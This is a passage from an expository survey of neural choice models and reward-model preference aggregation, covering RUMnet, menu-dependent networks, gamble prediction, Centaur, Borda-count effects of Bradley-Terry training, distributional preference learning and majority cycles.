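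Aouad and Désir prove that for any random utility model and any margin of error, some RUMnet matches every choice probability to within that margin. Their theorem assumes that utility is bounded and varies smoothly with the attributes, that the attributes lie in a closed and bounded set, and that menus have a maximum size. It also assumes that the unobserved attributes of options and customers are independent of each other. They also prove the converse, so RUMnets can express essentially only random utility models.

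There is also a bound on how much worse a trained RUMnet can do on new data than on its training data. The bound doesn't grow with K, the number of versions, but it grows exponentially with the size of the weights and the depth of the network. If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most 5 and the depth is three, one factor in the bound is about 22 million. The bound therefore gives little idea of how many records a real network needs.

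Aouad and Désir ran their tests on about 10,000 answers from Swissmetro, a survey on a proposed Swiss transport system, and about 400,000 hotel searches on Expedia. Each survey question offered up to three options, and each hotel search up to 39.

| Model | Correct, Swissmetro | Correct, Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit, linear scores | 62.3% | 30.6% |
| Mixture of linear logits | 65.2% | 31.7% |
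| Logit with a neural scorer | 77.1% | 41.2% |
| RUMnet | 79.3% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary network without a utility structure | 74.9% | 32.8% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 77.6% | 30.9% |

RUMnet beat the linear logit by 17.0 points on Swissmetro and 11.9 on Expedia. But a logit with a neural scorer, which still satisfies IIA for any given customer, achieved 14.8 and 10.6 points of that gain. The linear logit was also a weak baseline, because in its basic form customer information adds the same amount to every option's score and so doesn't affect the predictions. An economist would normally add hand-made terms, such as price multiplied by income, which might recover part of the difference.

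Moving from the neural logit to RUMnet gained 2.2 points on one dataset and 1.3 on the other. Aouad and Désir call the corresponding drop in loss significant on both, though the p-value on Swissmetro is 0.054, just above the usual threshold. On simulated data with two hidden types of customer, they found that more versions reduced the loss but larger networks hardly helped, so a more elaborate utility function didn't make up for a missing mixture.

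The random forest and the ordinary network, which have no utility structure, both did well with three transport options, and the forest even had a lower loss than RUMnet. On the hotel data, though, they barely improved on the linear logit. Aouad and Désir suspect that the number of inputs hurts these models, since they take in the attributes of all 39 hotels at once and have to learn the effect of a low price separately for each position, whereas RUMnet applies one utility function to every hotel.

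Interactions between attributes also explain much of the advantage in other datasets. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with the linear models that market researchers fit to surveys, again without hand-made interaction terms. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.9%. On choices between cars it rose from 61.8% to 68.8%, but the area under the curve, which measures how well the scores separate chosen from rejected options, hardly changed (0.659 against 0.661). The accuracy gain on cars may therefore reflect a better cut-off between yes and no more than a better ranking.

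RUMnet is a random utility model, so it still can't represent decoy effects. In such a model, someone who picks the steak from a menu of three ranks it highest of the three at that moment, and with the same ranking she would also pick it from any smaller menu that contained it. Adding an option can therefore never raise the probability of another. For the same reason, the model can't produce a compromise effect that raises the middle option's share, or pairwise cycles whose three probabilities add up to more than 200% (see the earlier section on cycles).

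### Networks that read the whole menu

To represent a decoy, an option's score has to depend on the other options. Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two designs. The first is called *First Evaluate Then Aggregate*, or FETA. It gives each option a basic score and adds the average of its adjustments for the other options on the menu:

score of A = U₀(A) + average of U₁(A, X) over every other option X.

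Suppose the noodles have a basic score of 1.0, the steak has 0.9, and the only nonzero adjustment is 0.4, for the hotel steak's effect on the steak. The noodles win on the menu of two, but on the menu of three the steak's score rises to 0.9 + (0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.1, so the steak wins. The formula can't represent an effect that requires two particular rivals to be present together, because each rival contributes the same amount to an item's score on every menu of a given size.

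The second design, *First Aggregate Then Evaluate* (FATE), turns every option into a vector, averages the vectors into a summary of the menu, and scores each option together with that summary. FATE's computation grows in proportion to the number of options, while FETA's grows with the square of that number. Pfannschmidt and colleagues left open exactly which choice patterns the two designs can express.

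Pfannschmidt and colleagues tested two menu-reading networks, FETA and FATE, on artificial tasks and real data. In one artificial task, the network had to pick every point that no other point on the menu beats on all counts. FETA scored 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a method picks the right options and avoids wrong ones. RankNet, the scalar method from web search, scored 0.61. In two tasks with images of handwritten digits, where the right answer depended on which other digits were present, FATE scored at least 0.97, while the scalar methods did no better than choosing every image. The gaps on real data were small. On Expedia hotels, FATE scored 0.197 and RankNet 0.164. On two collections of web searches, the better of the two menu-reading networks beat the best scalar method by about 0.02. They conclude that the real datasets contain only limited menu effects.

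Rosenfeld and colleagues build in more psychology. Their model computes several scores per option, compares each with a reference point that depends on the menu, treats losses differently from gains, and combines the results with weights that may also depend on the menu. It includes several older theories of choice as special cases. One of these uses the midpoint between the best and worst value on the menu as the reference point, and we can let losses count double. With taste and cheapness on a scale from 0 to 10, the decoy then works as follows:

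| Option | Taste | Cheapness | Score without the hotel steak | Score with the hotel steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 4 | 9 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Steak | 7 | 5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Hotel steak | 6 | 1 | – | −7.5 |

With two options, the midpoints are 5.5 for taste and 7 for cheapness. The steak gains 1.5 on taste but falls 2 short on cheapness, which counts as −4, so its total is −2.5. Adding the hotel steak lowers the cheapness midpoint to 5, so the first steak's price no longer counts as a loss, and that steak overtakes the noodles.

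Rosenfeld and colleagues use networks to learn the reference point and the weights in their model. They prove that with enough scores, and flexible enough functions to compute them, the model can express every rule that picks one option from each menu. But their construction can require many scores. It uses one score function for all the menus that fit a single ranking, and up to five more for each group of exceptions. The 24 scores in their main experiments would cover four such groups.

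Even a network that can represent every choice rule can identify a person's rule only from enough of her choices. The eight dinners from the beginning form 247 menus of two or more. If the diner's choices follow a strict ranking, 16 well-chosen comparisons are enough. But an arbitrary rule can treat every menu differently, so a learner has to see her choice from all 247. With 20 options there are more than a million menus, too many for anyone to choose from. A set-dependent network can therefore learn a person's rule only if menu effects follow a pattern that carries over between menus, such as the reference point above.

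Rosenfeld and colleagues gave each method 10,000 menus of at most 10 or 12 options and used half of the menus for training. Every version of their own model used linear scores, so comparing it with the linear logit isolates the benefit of taking the menu into account.

| Share of choices predicted | Flights | Hotels | News links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-dependent model | 45.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Linear logit | 38.4% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
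| SVMRank, another linear scorer | 40.3% | 31.3% | 37.7% |
| Deep Sets, a general network for sets | 40.4% | 29.9% | 37.5% |

The set-dependent network beat the best scalar method by 5.2 points on flights, but by only 0.2 on hotels and 0.3 on news, no more than about one standard error. Deep Sets, which is more flexible and has no psychological structure, did worse than the linear logit on hotels and news. Flight choices evidently depend on the menu, or at least on something correlated with it. For example, travellers who see only expensive flights may be booking late, and late bookers may care less about price. A set-dependent network would then predict their choices better even if each traveller had a fixed ranking.

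### Thousands of gambles

Websites don't record why the options on a menu differ, so experiments give a cleaner test. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as any earlier dataset. Participants worked online and received a payment based on one of their choices. The researchers trained models on about 9,000 pairs to predict what share of people would pick each gamble, then tested the models on the rest.

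Peterson and colleagues ordered the models from least to most flexible. In *expected utility theory*, a gamble's value is the sum of each payoff's utility multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has a value of 0.5 × u(100) if winning nothing has a utility of 0. The researchers let a network learn u instead of proposing a formula for it. In *prospect theory*, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people also distort the probabilities, and a second network learned this distortion. The next model was a scalar scorer, a network that could compute any value from a single gamble. The most flexible model was a pairwise network that took both gambles as input together.

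| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned functions | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted pairwise network | 84.8% |

Taking both gambles as input together, instead of scoring each alone, reduced the error more than any other change. People therefore seem to value a gamble partly by comparing it with the alternative, which a model that gives each gamble its own fixed score cannot represent. But the pairwise network predicted the majority choice just 2.5 percentage points more often than prospect theory, or in one more problem out of every 40.

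Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model that did as well. Their mixture of theories has two utility functions and two probability-distortion functions, blended using weights that small networks compute from both gambles. One of the learned utility functions gives losses extra weight, and the other treats gains and losses alike. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips these calculations and predicts a fixed probability. The model came within 0.7 points of the unrestricted network and needed less data to do well. It also predicted individual participants a little better than prospect theory did (mean squared error of 0.058 versus 0.063).

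The ranking of models depended on how much data they had. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, human-made theories tended to predict best. The best of these was BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's average payoff with four kinds of mental simulation. The learned version of expected utility needed about a quarter of the data to beat the classic formulas, and the learned version of prospect theory needed about a fifth. The unrestricted network needed more data and tended to fit noise when it had less. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple because small datasets couldn't support more complicated ones.

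### From online workers to the laboratory

Peterson and colleagues confirmed their main findings with 1,000 new problems and a new group of participants. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested a bigger change by comparing choices13k, a dataset from the same online project, with CPC15. CPC15 contains the choices 446 people made on 150 problems in laboratories at two Israeli universities. They trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. Because 150 problems are too few to train a network from scratch, they first trained the CPC15 network on artificial choices generated by BEAST.

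The table gives the typical error in the predicted share of people choosing a gamble, in percentage points. (These are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.)

| Model | Laboratory test problems | Online test problems |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then online choices | 11.7 | 10.0 |
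| Network trained on online choices only | 13.9 | 11.4 |

The network trained on laboratory choices clearly beats BEAST at predicting other laboratory choices, but does slightly worse than BEAST on the online choices. Both networks trained on the far larger online dataset also predict laboratory choices worse than BEAST does. Peterson and colleagues' pairwise design shows a similar pattern, with errors of about 14 points in the laboratory and 11.5 online. The two groups of people behaved differently. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the difference in errors, because the networks had learned the online choices well enough to predict new online problems.

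Thomas and colleagues looked for the kinds of gamble on which the two networks disagreed most. The networks disagreed more when one gamble was better than the other by a wider margin. The clearest cases involved *stochastic dominance*, in which one gamble gives at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching some amounts. In their example, gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. Gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A gives a 95% chance of at least $14, compared with 90% for B, and a 90% chance of $96, compared with 85%. For every other amount, A's chance is at least as good as B's.

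In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominant gamble in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were noisier. If 98% of attentive people choose the better gamble but a quarter of participants guess, the share drops to 86%. They therefore added to the laboratory network the assumption that some online participants guess and the rest make noisier choices. This cut its error on the online problems from 16.6 to 12.4 points and explained more than half of the difference between the datasets.

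The result also means that some of the larger networks' improvement over older theories may come from predicting the lapses of inattentive workers. Dominated gambles were among the problems on which Peterson and colleagues' best network differed most from those theories, and their mixture model has a special rule for such gambles. Learning the lapses is correct if the aim is to predict what online workers will click, but a model of what they want would have to separate lapses from preferences, and its accuracy on the same workers can't show whether it has.

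### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's responses in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each experiment in plain English, including the instructions, the options and what each participant did. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks from gambling to memory. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The resulting model, Centaur, reads the whole menu as text, so it is a set-dependent model.

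Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101, and compared it with Llama before the extra training and with specialised cognitive models, including a version of prospect theory. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what the person did, calculated from the model's average loss.

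| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Known task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the known experiments. The task with a new story is the *two-step task*. In the usual version, which Psych-101 includes, a person picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other, and then looks for treasure there. The test used magic carpets instead. For the third test, Psych-101 has slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model did little better there than guessing, which would give 33% accuracy, so the size of Centaur's lead mostly reflects how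 poorly that model carried over to the new task. Binz and colleagues had no cognitive model to compare with Centaur on logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted choices well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

Centaur therefore kept its lead over the cognitive model in the two-step task when the story and participants were new, whereas the gamble network lost its lead over BEAST when the experiment moved from the laboratory to the internet. This may be because Centaur was trained on 160 experiments with many kinds of participants and also receives a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so its predictions can reflect how careless or consistent that person is. The gamble networks received only the gambles, so they couldn't adjust their predictions for new people who behaved differently from the old ones.

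Most of the published criticism accepts that Centaur predicts well but disputes what this implies about cognition. Binz and colleagues present the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error, because Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought. On this view, Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. Binz and colleagues' paper partly answers this last point. In a study where people had to predict either other people's moves in economic games or those of an artificial agent, Centaur got 64% of the human responses right but only 35% of the artificial ones. This shows that the trained model is tuned to people, although the method might have learned the artificial agent equally well from suitable data.

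Suppose that in the two-step task, a spaceship makes one of its rare flights to the other planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who repeats what worked, a strategy psychologists call *model-free*, will choose the same spaceship again. Someone who plans, a strategy called *model-based*, will choose the other spaceship, which usually flies to that planet. People use either strategy or a mixture, and Centaur's runs showed a similar spread when Binz and colleagues let it play the task by itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning.

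The missing mechanism doesn't hurt predictions of choices in the same task, but it matters when someone changes the rules, for example by making both spaceships equally likely to reach either planet. A model with an explicit planning step implies that a planner would then treat the two spaceships as equivalent. To find out whether Centaur's prediction is right, one has to run the altered experiment on people.

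A third criticism, made in *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), is that models like Centaur do not cover every domain. The paper describes a Centaur experiment as a text that opens with instructions and to which an agent adds one response after another. Someone must therefore first put each experiment into words and decide which features of the situation to include. Binz and colleagues limit their own claim to experiments that can be expressed in natural language. This limit hardly matters for a choice between two gambles, because the payoffs and probabilities are the whole problem. But a diner also responds to the smell from the kitchen and to what the next table ordered, and Centaur can take these into account only if someone writes them down.

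## What does one network learn when many people's choices are pooled?

A Bradley-Terry scorer trained on many people's pooled choices ranks the options by how often each one wins against the others on average. This ranking can differ from the majority's preferences and from a ranking by average utility. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no single score can match all of them. Learning a separate ranking for each group of people avoids some of these problems, but anonymous pairwise choices often contain too little information to find the groups.

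### Three groups and a tie

Suppose a canteen has three equal groups of customers, who rank three dinners A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each person has a steady, transitive ranking, but two-thirds of the customers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s.

If the records contain each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry scorer gives all three dinners the same score, as it did for the single diner with cyclic choices. Its loss is 0.693 per record, compared with 0.637 for a pairwise model that gives each majority choice a probability of two-thirds. The scorer would make the same predictions if every customer were indifferent between the dinners, but none of these customers is indifferent. A third of them get their last choice whichever dinner the canteen serves.

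### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, defined *hidden context* as anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the network, such as who made the choice, their mood, or the criterion they were told to apply. They proved that when pooled data has hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In pairwise data, the equivalent is the option's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a scorer flexible enough to give each option any score.

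The result follows from how training changes the scores. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by an amount proportional to the probability the network gave the loser. For each option, these changes cancel when its predicted average win rate equals its actual win rate. An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the options by their actual win rates. In the three-group canteen, every dinner wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score.

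The option with the highest average win rate may not be the one most people prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three options. In a canteen version of it, 40% of customers rank the dinners curry, soup, salmon, and 60% rank them salmon, curry, soup. Curry has the highest average win rate against the other two dinners, 70% compared with 60% for salmon, although most customers prefer salmon.

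| Dinner | Against curry | Against salmon | Against soup | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 40% | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Salmon | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Soup | 0% | 40% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Salmon beats each of the other dinners with 60% of the vote, but the scorer ranks curry first because everyone prefers curry to soup. It predicts that 58% of customers would take curry over salmon, but only 40% would.

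Salmon may also have the highest average utility. Suppose the majority values salmon at 10, curry at 5 and soup at 4, and the minority agrees except that it values salmon at 3. The averages are then 7.2 for salmon, 5 for curry and 4 for soup. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores can produce a different ranking even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

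The result also depends on which dinners the canteen compares and how many records it has for each pair. Removing soup, which nobody ranks first, would make the scorer put salmon first instead of curry. If curry against salmon appears exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, curry and salmon get equal scores, and if it appears more often than that, salmon comes first. A developer can therefore change the ranking by changing how often each pair is shown, even if every customer's preferences stay the same.

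Customers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the salmon lovers claim to prefer soup to curry, curry's average win rate drops to 40% and soup's rises to 50%. Salmon, still at 60%, now comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have this incentive whenever they care about what the trained model will do.

### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions to illustrate a more serious problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. A response about the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and 0 to a high-income one, and a response on another subject is worth 1 to every student. The grant response then has an average utility of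 2, against 1 for the alternative. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the scorer rates it 1.39 points lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if the grant response were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average utility would be 0.4 and the alternative would be better, but every student would still make the same choice as before. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, also follows the Borda count when users differ.

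With pooled choices, the scores still rank the options by average utility if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent for each option, has the same distribution for all of them, and meets some mild conditions. The grant example breaks this assumption because income has a large effect on the value of one response and none on the value of the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of options that each person ranks below it, averaged over everyone. Someone's favourite option therefore counts the same whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers note that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

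### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each option, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement caused by hidden context, so it needn't shrink as the data grow. The simpler version still can't represent the three-group canteen, because A beats B more than half the time only if A has the higher mean, and the means can't form a cycle.

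In a synthetic test, options were numbers from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own value, while those above 0.8 were equally likely to be worth double their value or nothing. The option 0.9 has a higher average utility than 0.79, but its average win rate is only 50%, compared with 89% for 0.79. As the theorem predicts, the ordinary scorer followed the win rates. The distributional version gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread, correctly marking them as the ones affected by hidden context.

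The main test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, people picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The networks weren't told which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues then gave the networks pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each network scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

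| Network and training data | Scored harmful response higher | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scorer, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary scorer, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary scorer, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both, compared by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both, compared by low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of scores, both, compared by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
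| Set of scores, both, compared by low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the 1% quantile, a score that the response falls below only 1% of the time. Comparing responses by this score works because a harmful but helpful response gets high marks for helpfulness and low marks for harmlessness. The improvement comes entirely from this cautious rule, since both distributional networks did worse than the ordinary scorer when they compared responses by mean score. The test used fixed pairs of responses and didn't involve training a chatbot on the new scores, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work under optimisation.

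The spread also helped detect that the data mixed two criteria. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. For the second version of the network, the figures were 63%, 53% and 41%. Because the two versions differ so much on the same data, a single value doesn't show how much hidden context there is.

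Caution is the wrong rule for the college chatbot. Even if the network recovered everyone's utilities exactly, a cautious chatbot would still leave out the grant. The grant response would have a low score of 0, because 80% of students get nothing from it, while the alternative would have a low score of 1. Penalising disagreement protects people from responses that some find terrible, but it also removes responses that a minority badly needs.

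### When can one score match every majority?

Liu and colleagues ask when each response can be given one score so that, in every pair, the response preferred by the majority has the higher score. The scores don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Assuming no ties, they prove that such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. We have already seen why a cycle rules such scores out. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could start from any response, keep moving to one that beats it, and eventually return to a response we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We give the unbeaten response the top score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

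Training won't necessarily find scores that match every majority, even when such scores exist. The customers who disagree about curry and salmon have no majority cycle, so a scalar scorer can match every majority by scoring salmon 3, curry 2 and soup 1. But Bradley-Terry training puts curry first when every pair is equally common in the data.

To estimate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues assume that each labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of the others. In their simplest model, called *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely. With three labellers and three responses, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. If we divide 99 responses into 33 separate trios, each trio independently has a 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance that no trio has one is 15%. With 300 responses, it is 0.3%. Liu and colleagues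 prove that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

They call impartial culture a strong and often unrealistic assumption, so they extend the result to a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeller draws a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then draws second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1, at a rate that depends on the bounds and the number of labellers.

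Liu and colleagues conclude from this that chatbots trained on reward models will fail to represent human preferences effectively. But their second model gives little support for such a strong conclusion. In that model, a labeller ranks response i above response j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j), where w_i and w_j are the responses' weights. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. A reward model can therefore represent the whole population perfectly, and the cycles arise only because a small group of labellers differs from it by chance. For three responses with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle is 2.5% with three labellers but below 0.1% with 101. The cycles are sampling noise for a developer who uses labellers as a sample of the public, but they matter if those labellers are the only people whose preferences count, as on a committee.

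In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the probability grows with the number of responses, but Dong, Yu and Poupart describe it as growing with the number of annotators.

The other assumptions are also questionable. Labellers usually compare a few pairs instead of ranking hundreds of responses. Independent draws from one set of weights also leave out stable groups, such as students with high and low incomes, which could produce cycles that persist however many people we ask. But some kinds of disagreement can't produce cycles. The economist Duncan Black published an example of this in 1948. Suppose customers differ only in how spicy they like their food, and of two dinners on the same side of their ideal, each prefers the closer one. Then the majority preferences of an odd number of customers can't form a cycle.

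A cycle may do little harm. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The fourth also has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry scorer would put it first. Under the paper's assumptions, though, a response that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, the probability that one exists is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses. When none exists, the Nash method from the section on cycles would mix several responses instead of settling on one.

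### Richer features reveal more disagreement

Liu and colleagues treat every response as distinct, but a reward model must give the same score to responses with identical features. Dong and colleagues show that this changes how the pooled disagreement appears. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal model that predicts the true pooled probability for every pair, and divide the extra loss exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from merging responses that people distinguish, and the *agreement cost* comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score.

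In the three-group canteen, the best scorer's loss is 0.057 per record higher than the ideal model's. If the features can't distinguish A from C, B wins half its comparisons with the merged pair on average. Predicting a tie is then the best any model can do with these features, so the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. Adding a feature that separates A from C reveals the cycle, which no score can fit, so the whole 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

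Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on each part. The bound on the embedding loss is twice the average squared error that merging causes in the win probabilities. The bound on the agreement cost is proportional to a weighted share of the trios that form a clear cycle. If each new feature only separates responses that were previously merged, adding features can't increase the error from merging. It also can't lower the guaranteed minimum share of cycles, which depends on that error, though the actual share may rise or fall. A similar result holds for direct preference optimisation.

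In Dong and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, adding dimensions reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that a representation can be too small or too large.

But adding features can't raise the lowest loss that a scorer could reach on the same data. If a new feature separates two responses, the scorer can still give them the same score. Any rise in the total must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the allowed scores. In the canteen example, the total stays at 0.057 and only its label changes. This is a good reason not to expect better features to resolve disagreements between people. It is a poor reason to remove features, because merging A and C hides the disagreement about them without helping anyone get the dinner they prefer.

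### Can pairwise answers reveal the groups?

Very different populations can give the same pairwise data. This can prevent us from finding the groups in a population and fitting a score to each when one score can't represent everyone. Suppose half of one canteen's customers rank the dinners A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another canteen, all six possible rankings are equally common. B is nobody's favourite in the first canteen but is the favourite of a third of the customers in the second. Yet every pair splits 50–50 in both, so no network trained on anonymous pairs can distinguish them.

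When all three dinners are on the menu, B gets no orders in one canteen and a third of them in the other, so the two canteens can be told apart. For three options, pairwise choices and choices from the full menu together determine how common each ranking is. For example, the people who rank the dinners C, A, B are exactly those who prefer A to B but don't pick A from the full menu. Their share is therefore the share who choose A over B minus the share who choose A from all three.

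Raheja and Pochhi's survey states the general result that pairwise preferences can't identify the types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Such rankings aren't always sufficient. Suppose half of one population ranks four options A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The rankings of any three options occur in the same proportions in both populations. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who put A first prefer C to D or D to C.

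We can also distinguish these populations by recording which answers came from the same person. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the first population, but D to C in the second. Two linked pairwise answers per person are enough here, so removing annotators' identities from a dataset can destroy information that collecting more anonymous answers would not recover.

Asking the same person the same question twice also helps distinguish stable disagreement between people from randomness in their answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split could mean two stable camps, everyone answering at random, or people having no preference but being required to pick. Suppose half of the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two different people then disagree 50% of the time, but one person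 asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. The 32-point gap measures the stable disagreement between people. If everyone answered at random, the gap would be zero.

Repeated questions can't separate random answers from forced ones, so Saravanan and colleagues also add an option to abstain. In their simulations, only repeats and abstentions together reliably showed whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the responses or ask for more information. They tested the method only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions, including that a person's two answers are independent once we know her type. But someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a stable preference.

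### Mixtures, personal scorers and the worst-off group

A *mixture model* assumes that each choice comes from one of a few types of people, each with its own scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer the types and train a separate chatbot policy for each. They use expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess at each type's scores and then repeats two steps. It estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, then refits the scores using those probabilities as weights. For example, suppose type 1 gives probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90% to an annotator's three answers, while type 2 gives them 30%, 40% and 20%. If the types are equally common, she has about a 95% probability of belonging to type 1, so her answers count almost entirely towards that type's scores.

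Assuming that people fall into a few types can make up for some of the missing information. With three options, a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types has five unknowns (two score gaps for each type and the share of people in type 1) but only three pairwise probabilities to estimate them from. With 50 options, it has 99 unknowns and 1,225 probabilities. Having more probabilities than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and the estimated types may be wrong if people's preferences don't fit the model.

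There is some evidence that mixtures help predict people's choices. RUMnet, the averaging network from the previous section, did slightly better than a single neural scorer. But better predictions don't show that the versions it averages correspond to real groups of people.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry types, each with its own rate of random guessing. In simulations, the method recovered up to four types well but did worse with five. On pairs held back from training, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

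Some of the types reflected factual mistakes. For one model, two types with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver as the third-largest US city on the list, while the most common type ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors can look like separate types. They fitted human answers to the moral dilemmas for comparison but ran the held-out tests only on language models, so the study doesn't show that mixtures predict people's answers better.

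A *personal scorer* doesn't assume that people fall into a few types, but it needs answers from every person. By the earlier estimate, identifying one person's lexicographic order over ten attributes takes about 32 well-chosen questions, so 1,000 people would have to answer 32,000 in total. Developers can reduce this number by training the features on everyone's choices and only the last layer on each person's own. This works if the same features matter to everyone and people differ only in how they weigh them.

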